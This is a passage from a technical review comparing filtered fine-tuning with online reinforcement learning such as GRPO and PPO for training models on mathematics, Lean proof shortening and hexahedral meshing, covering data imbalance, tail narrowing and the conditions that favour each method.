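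samples. Here |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, ε is the share of prompts on which the result may fall short, δ is the probability it may leave on other responses, and ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a fixed δ, this matches the lower limit up to logarithmic factors. Filtering is therefore close to the best possible use of samples from the starting model, as long as that model gives good responses often enough.

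Using a reinforcement-learning objective does not remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues also analyse a method related to DPO that learns from pairs of the starting model's responses. Its guarantee requires at least as much coverage as the one for filtering, and the best response must also be clearly more probable than the second best.

This dependence disappears when the method samples online and receives a bonus for exploring. The number of samples needed then depends on how hard the family of models is to explore. For models whose scores are linear in d known features, that number grows polynomially with d, while filtering can need exponentially many samples. The score of one response gives information about others with similar features, so the method can work out which response is best without drawing it by chance. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives much less guidance,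 because all wrong answers get the same reward.

Good coverage may be common on easier benchmarks. The models that Huang and colleagues tested almost always gave at least one correct answer in 50 samples per prompt, although some tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where guessing helps. On problems like these, a single round of filtering should usually leave correct answers to train on.

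Neither result covers standard GRPO. The lower limit applies to methods that use only the starting model's samples, but GRPO also samples from policies that have already improved. The guarantee requires an exploration bonus, which GRPO lacks. Whether GRPO finds a rare answer depends on how much the model learns from other problems, and the theory does not estimate that.

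## Easy problems dominating the filtered data

Apart from how it treats wrong answers, filtered fine-tuning may fall behind because easy problems dominate its training data. Filtering keeps more responses to easy problems than to hard ones, so the training set consists mostly of answers to problems the model could already solve. If this imbalance were the main cause, a better-balanced training set would close the gap with GRPO. In experiments, balancing the data helps, especially with weaker models, but the imbalance probably explains only part of the gap.

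### Two problems, 192 samples each

Suppose a trainer samples 192 responses to each of two problems, an easy one with a pass rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a pass rate of 0.05. The filter keeps only correct responses, about 173 for the easy problem and 10 for the hard one, so the easy problem supplies 95% of the training examples. GRPO draws the two problems equally often and ignores any group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. With groups of eight, that leaves 57% of the groups for the easy problem and 34% of those for the hard one.

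Counting examples exaggerates the imbalance, because imitating an answer the model already gives changes the model very little. In the simplest case, each problem has one right response and one wrong one, and imitating the right one raises its logit by 1 minus its probability. These increases add up to 173 × 0.1 = 17.3 for the easy problem and 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 for the hard one. GRPO's totals for the same 192 samples are about 40 and 23, almost the same ratio.

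Crowding can still do harm when training takes many small steps instead of a single update, because 95% of the steps would go to a problem from which the model has little left to learn. Real responses vary in wording, so imitating the 173 responses to the easy problem keeps changing the model even when its pass rate can hardly rise. The model may also memorise the ten responses to the hard problem after several passes over them.

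Pass rates in real training sets are often this uneven. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solves about 40% of the problems in DeepMath, a large math dataset, and almost never solves about 18%. In Chaudhry's mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses were for hard problems.

### Caps, extra sampling and weights

Trainers can correct the imbalance by capping the number of correct responses they keep per problem, by sampling hard problems until each has enough correct responses, or by keeping all the correct responses and weighting each by a factor such as 1/p, where p is the problem's pass rate. The table shows each remedy applied to the two problems, with the easy one first.

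| Method | Responses sampled | Responses used | Total push at the first update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain filtering | 192 and 192 | 173 and 10 | 17 and 9.5 |
| Cap of 10 per problem | 192 and 192 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 9.5 |
| Sampling until 40 are correct | 44 and 800 | 40 and 40 | 4 and 38 |
| Weighting by 1/p | 192 and 192 | 173 and 10 | 19 and 190 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 192 and 192 | 109 and 65 | 40 and 23 |

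Each remedy favours the hard problem about tenfold, which goes well past GRPO's balance. The cap also discards 163 correct responses, extra sampling more than doubles the number of samples, and weighting makes the update depend heavily on ten responses that may be unrepresentative. Neither a cap nor a weight helps with a problem that has no correct responses.

All three remedies balance the responses across a given set of problems, while prompt selection decides which problems are in the set. A trainer can select problems carefully and still keep 173 responses to one problem and 10 to another.

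### Balancing half a million solutions

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of balancing, began by examining MetaMathQA, a popular training set built by rejection sampling from GPT-3.5. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original MATH training set but supplied only 10.5% of the sampled responses. About half of the problems at that level had no correct response.

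They then built three training sets of about 590,000 examples each from the problems in GSM8K and MATH. The first used plain filtering, with the same number of attempts at every problem. The second aimed for 40 correct responses to each problem. The third made the number of correct responses proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. Because the sets use the same problems and are the same size, the comparison tests only how the examples are distributed across problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

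| Model trained | Plain filtering | 40 per problem | More for harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Favouring hard problems raised accuracy by 4.5 points for the two weaker models and by about one point for the two stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. The gains were mostly on harder benchmarks. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 38.7% to 45.5% on MATH but fell from 82.3% to 81.1% on GSM8K.

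Tong and colleagues found that one correct response per hard problem was not enough, since accuracy on MATH barely changed when they added a response for every problem that plain filtering had missed. Easy problems needed far fewer responses. In small training sets that favoured hard problems, guaranteeing one response to each easy problem raised accuracy on GSM8K by about eight points.

Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million responses to balance their dataset and kept well under 1% of them. Generating the responses took roughly 160 days of computing on a single A100 GPU. They argue that a slightly less complete dataset would have required far less computing and might have worked as well.

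All the responses came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which DeepSeek had already trained with GRPO. DeepSeekMath-7B trained on the set weighted most toward hard problems averaged 49.4%, about the same as the RL model's 49.3%, but it was trained to imitate that model's responses. Plain filtering of the same source gave 48.3%, so the weighting added only about one point.

### Tail narrowing

Repeating the filter can make the imbalance worse. If one round raises the easy problem's pass rate in the example from 0.9 to 0.97 and lowers the hard problem's from 0.05 to 0.03, the ratio of easy to hard responses kept grows from 18 to about 32. Ding, Xi and colleagues call this gradual loss of solutions to hard problems "tail narrowing" in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024). The responses they kept from their models were shorter, more predictable and more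 often about easy problems than the human-written solutions were.

Unlike Tong and colleagues, they trained each model on its own responses. They started from human solutions, then ran three rounds of filtering with eight samples per problem. In other runs, they drew up to 64 or 128 extra samples for problems the model usually failed. They also tried hints, where the model continued from the opening steps of a human solution. The training problems came from AQuA, GSM8K and MATH, and the table shows average accuracy on these datasets in percent.

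| Model | Human solutions only | 8 samples | Up to 64 extra | Up to 128 extra | Hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 55.0 |

Up to 64 extra samples raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3 points, but for Mistral-7B this only recovered the accuracy lost to ordinary filtering. Doubling the limit to 128 added almost nothing and lowered accuracy on two models. For Llama2-7B, the share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 52.6% to 80.7%, but this took seven times as much sampling.

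Hints did better than the 128-sample runs with about a quarter as many samples, but they also gave the model parts of solutions it had not found itself, so the improvement reflects new information as well as better-balanced data. The same applies to the accuracy gain in an earlier test, in which Ding and colleagues added a human solution for every unsolved problem.

More recent work still uses extra sampling. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples 2 responses to each problem, then 10 more for each problem still unsolved, then another 100 for any that remain. This procedure would almost certainly find a correct response to the problem with a 0.05 pass rate, but sampling stops soon after the first success, so that problem may still have only one or two examples.

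*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) instead injects random embeddings (vectors like those that represent tokens inside the model) so that the same number of samples solves more hard problems. With eight samples per problem, the share of hard problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 23.8% to 49.7%. Although this share doubled, fine-tuning on the new responses beat fine-tuning on ordinary ones by only 1.66 points.

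### Selecting prompts

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that reinforcement learning does better than supervised learning on unfamiliar data because GRPO learns only from prompts with mixed outcomes. They tested this with models that read images, on two tasks: naming an object and drawing a box around an object described in a sentence. They sampled eight responses to each training example and labeled the example easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise.

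The supervised runs trained on the correct labels supplied with the images, so they could learn from hard examples that the model had never answered correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Familiar photographs" are test images of the same kind as the training images, and the last two columns are averages over four benchmarks of a different kind.

| Training | Familiar photographs, 7B | Unfamiliar data, 3B | Unfamiliar data, 7B |
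| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, all examples | 93.7 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, medium only | 92.2 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Supervised, easy and medium | 91.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 |

Supervised training without the hard examples beat GRPO on unfamiliar data. On image classification, it also took about a fifth as long as GRPO, including the time to grade the examples. Training only on hard examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 on artistic pictures of objects. Hard examples also produced larger gradients, so even a small share of them had a strong influence.

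Here the hard examples did the harm and adding easy ones helped, which is nearly the opposite of the crowding problem. Filtered fine-tuning already leaves out problems the model never solves, since it has no correct response to keep, so it selects much the same prompts as Lu and colleagues' best method. In a further test on questions that combine images and reasoning, mostly mathematics, Lu and colleagues included filtered fine-tuning on the model's own responses. It averaged 47.6% against GRPO's 48.1% on the smaller model and 53.2% against 53.1% on the larger. Selecting medium examples scored higher, at 50.1% and 55.3%, but those runs imitated solutions from a much larger teacher model.

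*EmbodiedMind* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar selection to train a model for robots. It keeps the medium-difficulty examples and a limited share of the easy ones in its filtering stage, and saves the hard ones for reinforcement learning.

Chaudhry applied GRPO's selection rule to filtering on the counting problems, and it did not help. The rule removed 20 of the 34 hard problems but only 7 of the 33 easy ones. It barely changed the balance of the kept responses, of which hard problems supplied 7.5% before and at most 9% after. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether a cap would have worked.

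Bauer and colleagues also varied the prompts, but only under GRPO. On spatial reasoning, as on counting, a small mixed set could do as well as a much larger easy one, with 100 mixed problems giving 56.6% accuracy and 500 easy ones 53.1%. At equal sizes, mixed sets were 6.7 points ahead with 100 examples, 2.4 behind with 200 and 2.6 ahead with 500. On graph problems, however, easy sets did better at every size, partly because responses to the harder graphs often exceeded the length limit. Even on counting, accuracy with mixed problems fell from 44.2% with 100 examples to 35.5% with 500, for the same number of updates. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that GRPO, too, is sensitive to which problems it trains on.

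### More weight for rare successes

GRPO may itself give hard problems too little weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares it with MaxRL, which weights each prompt by approximately 1/p, where p is the model's pass rate on that prompt. MaxRL averages over a prompt's correct responses and then subtracts the average over all its responses. In a group of eight responses, the positive weights add up to 7/8 if one is correct and 1/8 if seven are. GRPO gives the same total in both cases.

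MaxRL did better than GRPO on all the models and tasks tested, and on mathematics it was up to 20 times as efficient at turning extra attempts into solved problems. The experiment changes how prompts are weighted, but MaxRL still samples online and learns from wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't test prompt selection or the balance of a filtered dataset. The result is still relevant to filtering because a trainer who averages over each prompt's kept responses already uses the same weighting, which seems to work better than GRPO's. NFT also improved when it gave more weight to prompts with low pass rates.

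*RL2ML* argues, on purely theoretical grounds, that 1/p can be too strong a weight. It studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is the MaxRL weighting. At γ = 1, before any baseline is subtracted, a group with one correct answer produces an update of the same typical size as a group with eight. The first update comes from a single response, so the variance due to the choice of response is eight times as large. The best γ depends on this noise, on how readily each problem improves and on whether the goal is pass@1 or pass@k.

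### How much crowding could explain

The problems in Chaudhry's easy set all had high pass rates, so none could take up much more of the filtered data than the others. GRPO still led by 8.4 points in greedy accuracy, compared with 9.2 on the mixed set, and by 16.6 points in sampled accuracy, compared with 22.7, so most of its lead was present even without some problems dominating the data. Such dominance may partly explain the larger lead on the mixed set, but mixed problems also gave GRPO more to learn from.

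Xiong and colleagues' results are also evidence against crowding as the main cause. Their online filtering had no cap to balance easy and hard problems, yet with importance ratios and clipping it came within a point of GRPO. Crowding may do less harm when the trainer uses each response only briefly before sampling new ones.

None of these balancing experiments compares a model trained on a balanced set of its own responses with GRPO on the same problems. The simplest such test would cap the number of correct responses kept per problem in Chaudhry's mixed set, which would need no new samples for filtering. In that set, 95 of the 100 problems had at least one correct response, so a cap of ten would leave at most 950 training responses.

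## Tasks where filtered fine-tuning matches or wins

Filtered fine-tuning has matched or beaten online reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, on shortening formal proofs and, less directly, on a geometry problem. Any explanation of the usual gap must also account for these results. But each comparison favored filtered fine-tuning in some way, for example by using an unstable form of reinforcement learning or a score that counts only the best of many attempts.

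### Grade-school mathematics in 2024

In early 2024, filtering looked like the better method for mathematics. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, a form of iterated filtering, on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of short word problems. In each round of filtering, they drew 96 responses per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, added the rest to the data from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model again from its original weights. PPO drew four responses per question at a time. On GSM8K, they ran both methods with and without first fine-tuning on human solutions.

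| Task and model | Start, greedy | Filtering, greedy | PPO, greedy | Filtering, pass@96 | PPO, pass@96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning, 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 | 80 | 77 |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning, 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 | 88 | 85 |
| GSM8K without fine-tuning, 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| GSM8K without fine-tuning, 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 | 83 | 83 |
| SVAMP without fine-tuning, 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 | 70 | 72 |
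| SVAMP without fine-tuning, 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 | 93 | 89 |

Filtering had higher greedy accuracy than PPO in four of the six comparisons, by 2 to 18 points. PPO led by one point in the other two.

Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. Both methods mostly reinforced solutions that the model could already produce, so PPO found few new solutions to learn from. As evidence, they note that pass@96 stopped rising early in training. A 7-billion-parameter model with only light supervised fine-tuning already reached a pass@96 of 76%, close to the 80% it reached with filtering. Rewarding partial solutions or adding a learned reward model made little difference to final accuracy. They also point out that mathematics problems involve no randomness between the model's choices, and imitation tends to do well in such settings.

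Part of filtering's lead came from where the two methods started. Filtering always restarted from the pre-trained model, while PPO continued from a model already fine-tuned for four passes over the human solutions, which had made its outputs somewhat less varied. When PPO started after two passes, its pass@96 on GSM8K rose from 77% to 80%, level with filtering. Its greedy accuracy barely changed, at 43%, so the starting point does not explain filtering's lead in greedy accuracy.

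PPO's baseline may also have hurt its performance. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that the second network PPO uses for its baseline barely beats chance at ranking alternative steps in a solution. They replaced that network with sampling, where the current model writes a few continuations from each of several points in a response, and their average reward becomes the baseline at that point. On GSM8K and the harder MATH, this method beat all the others they tried, including iterated filtering, when each trained on 64 responses per question. VinePPO's continuations were in addition to those 64, so it did more sampling than the other methods.

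*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on GSM8K in one setting, where a model with 150 million parameters reached 60% with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of filtering. Three rounds may have been too few, since Havrilla and colleagues' models needed about four rounds when they started without fine-tuning.

### Longer training and longer answers

Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs on GSM8K peaked after 30,000 to 60,000 responses. Reinforcement learning runs in later work kept improving for much longer. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, online filtering would also have won if training had stopped at 60,000 responses. GRPO overtook it only after more than 400,000 responses and finished less than a point ahead.

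The problems also became harder and the answers longer. A GSM8K solution takes a few lines, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a competition problem. In Chen and colleagues' runs with long answers, filtering fell well behind DAPO on AIME 2024 but not on the easier AMC 2023. The claim that neither method explores much is therefore reasonable for short word problems. It fits less well when a model must learn to combine skills or find shortcuts, since reinforcement learning did this much better than filtering in controlled experiments.

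Training on wrong responses is not always necessary, even when responses are long. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on only correct or only wrong responses often did about as well as training on both. Using both fitted the training data best, while using only wrong responses generalised best. The correct-only runs differed from plain filtering because the trainer computed every response's advantage before dropping the wrong ones, so the correct responses kept the weights they would have had in the full method.

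### Shortening formal proofs

When the task is shortening formal proofs, the better method depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs automatically. Other models often write correct proofs that are far longer than necessary. A shorter proof counts as a success if it is valid, and the more it cuts from the original length, the better it scores.

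In each round of filtering, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs. Gu and colleagues kept the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter, fine-tuned the model on it, and started the next round from the shortened proofs. For reinforcement learning, they used a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per proof and a reward equal to the fraction by which each attempt shortened the proof.

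The evaluation used 194 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition-style math problems, and 75 proofs from PutnamBench, which draws on a harder university competition. The table shows the average percentage by which each model shortened the proofs after an automatic clean-up.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
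| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| One round of filtering | 33.4 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 22.5 |
| Two rounds | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

The reinforcement-learning run, which used GRPO, started from a model that had already gone through two rounds of filtered fine-tuning, so the experiment compares two ways to continue training that model and does not test GRPO from the beginning. On single attempts, reinforcement learning added 18.5 points on miniF2F and 8.0 on PutnamBench, while a third round of filtering added 3.9 and 1.3. On the best of 32 attempts, the third round added 1.7 points on miniF2F and 1.6 on PutnamBench, while reinforcement learning added 0.3 on miniF2F and lost 3.6 on PutnamBench.

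Filtering wins on miniF2F by average percentage saved, but the margin is too small to matter. By average length, the best of 32 attempts was 153 tokens after filtering and 152 after reinforcement learning. The difference is larger on PutnamBench, where the average was 1,161 tokens after filtering and 1,258 after reinforcement learning. PutnamBench proofs are also more than four times as long as the average training proof, so the reinforcement-learned model may have lost variety that it needed for unfamiliar inputs.

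Best-of-32 is a sensible measure for this task because Lean can check every attempt when the model is used. Gu and colleagues relied on these checks to sample many shorter proofs from the filtered model, keep the best one, and try to shorten it again. After eight rounds, the miniF2F proofs were 87.9% shorter on average and the PutnamBench proofs were 57.2% shorter.

Filtering improved the best of 32 in every round of proof shortening, whereas training only on correct answers lowered pass@256 in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that each round of proof shortening used at most one new solution per input proof, so easy proofs could not dominate the data. The inputs also changed between rounds as the proofs became shorter.

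### Dividing solids into blocks

Reinforcement learning fails most dramatically on a geometry task outside language modelling. In *HexIt*, Narayanan and Persson (2026) trained a small neural network to divide solids into six-sided blocks, which engineers use in simulations. The network adds one edge, face or corner at a time, and a typical solution takes about 150 decisions. A random policy solved none of the test solids.

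The network first learned to imitate solutions constructed by rule. It then went through up to five rounds of filtering on 12,000 training solids, many of them chamfered (with some edges and corners cut off at a slant). Each round searched mainly for solutions to unsolved solids and kept at most two per solid. These rounds raised the share of large chamfered solids solved within 20 attempts from 20.3% to 35.5%, and the share of small ones from 91.5% to 94.4%.

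Fresh solutions seem to have caused the improvement. In a control run, Narayanan and Persson repeated the later rounds with the same number of updates but only the solutions from the first round. The validation score rose from 53.3% to 54.0%, compared with 57.4% in the main run. The difference between the final scores is just within the range expected from chance, and they ran the control only once.

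The comparison with reinforcement learning was much smaller, with 64 small chamfered solids and three iterations. Each iteration consisted of 16 attempts per solid followed by up to 1,000 updates. All methods started from the network trained only to imitate constructed solutions. The method closest to filtering was POPO, which learns only from successful attempts and adds terms that keep the policy near its earlier versions. The table gives the percentage of solids solved.

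| Method | Training solids, one attempt | Solids held aside, one attempt | Validation, one attempt | Validation, best of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 31.3 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 94.4 |
| POPO, likelier successes weighted more | 38.8 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 90.6 |
| POPO, equal weights | 31.1 | 33.2 | 47.4 | 94.3 |
| PPO with a limit on policy change | 16.6 | 18.3 | 35.4 | 87.0 |
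| GRPO with a limit | 18.1 | 22.7 | 39.8 | 86.3 |
| VinePPO with a limit | 10.0 | 14.0 | 27.1 | 79.8 |
| PPO without a limit | 0.6 | 2.4 | – | – |
| GRPO without a limit | 0.4 | 1.1 | – | – |

PPO, GRPO and VinePPO all made the policy worse, and PPO and GRPO nearly destroyed it when there was no limit on how far it could move. Learning only from successes was much safer, but at this scale it helped only on the training solids, and only with one choice of weights. Neither version of POPO improved the validation score. The full filtering procedure did improve the policy, but it was not in this comparison and had far more solids to learn from.

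The reinforcement-learning methods also had a different reward. POPO used only success or failure, while the others received a reward after every move that depended on how irregular the blocks were. Narayanan and Persson suspect that this reward was part of the problem, because a solution must make the blocks much less regular before it can finish. For PPO this is plausible. GRPO, however, used only the total reward of an attempt:

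$$R = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_0) + \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - 0.1\,\frac{n}{T}$$

Here Φ measures the regularity of a state, s₀ and s_end are the first and last states, n is the number of moves, and T depends on the size of the solid. The intermediate values of Φ cancel, so they cannot explain why GRPO failed. But even when all 16 attempts at a solid failed, GRPO still had a gradient favouring the failures that ended less badly.

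The updates were probably too large. The limit on policy change could stop training no earlier than update 20, and it did so at that point in every iteration. By then the policy had moved two to four times as far as intended. The limited runs therefore made only 60 updates in total, while POPO made 3,000. Without the limit, training continued for 1,000 updates on each batch, long enough for the samples to become badly outdated. All the methods used optimiser settings designed for imitation, and Narayanan and Persson did not tune them for this comparison. A smaller learning rate and fresher samples might have prevented the collapse.

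### Diminishing returns

Repeated filtering usually brings its largest gains early. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used it to adapt a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover from competition problems to optimisation theory. The model suggests one proof step at a time while a search program tries different combinations of steps. Two rounds of filtering raised pass@1 on 400 optimisation theorems from 13.25% to 28.75%, and pass@32 from 32% to 50%. Most of the improvement came from the first round, and further rounds added progressively less.

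The geometry task followed a similar pattern. In one run, filtering found solutions to 7,094 training solids in the first round, then to 896, 421, 213 and 164 more in the next four. Each round solves the problems that are easiest for the current policy, so the remaining ones are harder.

Li and colleagues did not train a model with online reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether it would have done better or kept improving for longer. They also cannot show how much of the improvement came from filtering, because training also introduced theorems from optimisation and related fields. Fine-tuning directly on formal versions of textbook proofs made the prover worse, apparently because their style differed too much from its own. Filtered fine-tuning, which used proofs the prover had found itself, avoided this problem.

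Li and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer steps from successful proofs over steps that failed or did not lead to a proof. Their best version raised pass@1 from 28.75% to 37.75% and pass@32 from 50% to 55.25%. The prover could therefore still learn from failures after two rounds of filtering, even without online reinforcement learning.

### Conditions that favour filtering

| | Havrilla and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Narayanan and Persson | Li and colleagues |
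| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of filtering | 2 to 5 | 3 | 3 or 5 | 2 |
| Starting policy | 3% to 48% greedy accuracy | Shortens miniF2F proofs by 18% in one attempt | Solves 92% of small and 20% of large chamfered solids in 20 attempts | Proves 13% of theorems at pass@1 |
| Measure on which filtering led | Greedy accuracy, in four of six comparisons | Best of 32 | No direct comparison with full filtering | No reinforcement learning |
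| Stability of reinforcement learning | Needed a penalty to prevent collapse | Steady on miniF2F, uneven on PutnamBench | Got worse or collapsed | – |

Filtered fine-tuning learns quickly in its first few rounds, so it can lead when the training budget is small or when reinforcement learning stops improving early, as PPO did in 2024. In proof shortening, two rounds of filtering had already used up much of this early advantage before reinforcement learning took over.

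The starting policy can be inaccurate as long as it succeeds often enough to provide examples. The Llama models solved only about 5% of SVAMP problems at first, but filtered fine-tuning raised this to 58% and 69%, because they could solve about a third of the problems when given 96 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models also learned a good deal about unfamiliar puzzles from correct answers alone. A strong starting policy can make up for old samples. Lu, Fan and colleagues got competitive results from a fixed dataset, although they also trained on wrong answers.

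Which method is better also depends on how success is measured. In the proof-shortening results, reinforcement learning is clearly better when users need one good answer, but filtering does as well or better when they can check 32 answers and keep the best. This pattern is not general, since filtering narrowed the model's range of answers more than GRPO did in some mathematics experiments. On SVAMP, filtering did better on single answers, and the two methods were close on pass@96.

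Filtering is also easier to keep stable. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs collapsed after a little over a hundred updates. The runs also needed a low learning rate and changes to the network that supplied the baseline, while filtering worked with ordinary fine-tuning settings. When filtering did go wrong, the damage was usually mild. In one of the two geometry runs, the validation score peaked at 56.7% in the third round and fell to 54.4% by the fifth, so the researchers kept the third-round policy. This makes filtering attractive when there is little time for tuning or when a task requires a long sequence of decisions with few mistakes.

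Filtering is not always more efficient than online reinforcement learning. On GSM8K after fine-tuning, filtering used about ten times as many responses as PPO, but both took about a day because PPO needed more memory and used smaller batches. When Havrilla and colleagues cut filtering from 96 responses per question to four, it needed about as many responses as PPO, but accuracy fell by a few points. GRPO needs less memory than PPO, so filtering's advantage is probably smaller now. In Chaudhry's experiment, filtering took less training time than GRPO on two problem sets and more on the third.

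Gu and colleagues used 16 GPUs for each round of fine-tuning and 32 for reinforcement learning, but they do not give running times, so either method could have used more GPU time in total. In the geometry task, a full run took about 27 GPU-hours and nearly 12,000 CPU-hours, and sampling new solutions accounted for 70% to 82% of the CPU time in each round. Because the policy stays fixed during a round, many CPUs can search at once without waiting for updates. Filtering is therefore a better choice when CPUs are plentiful and GPUs are scarce.
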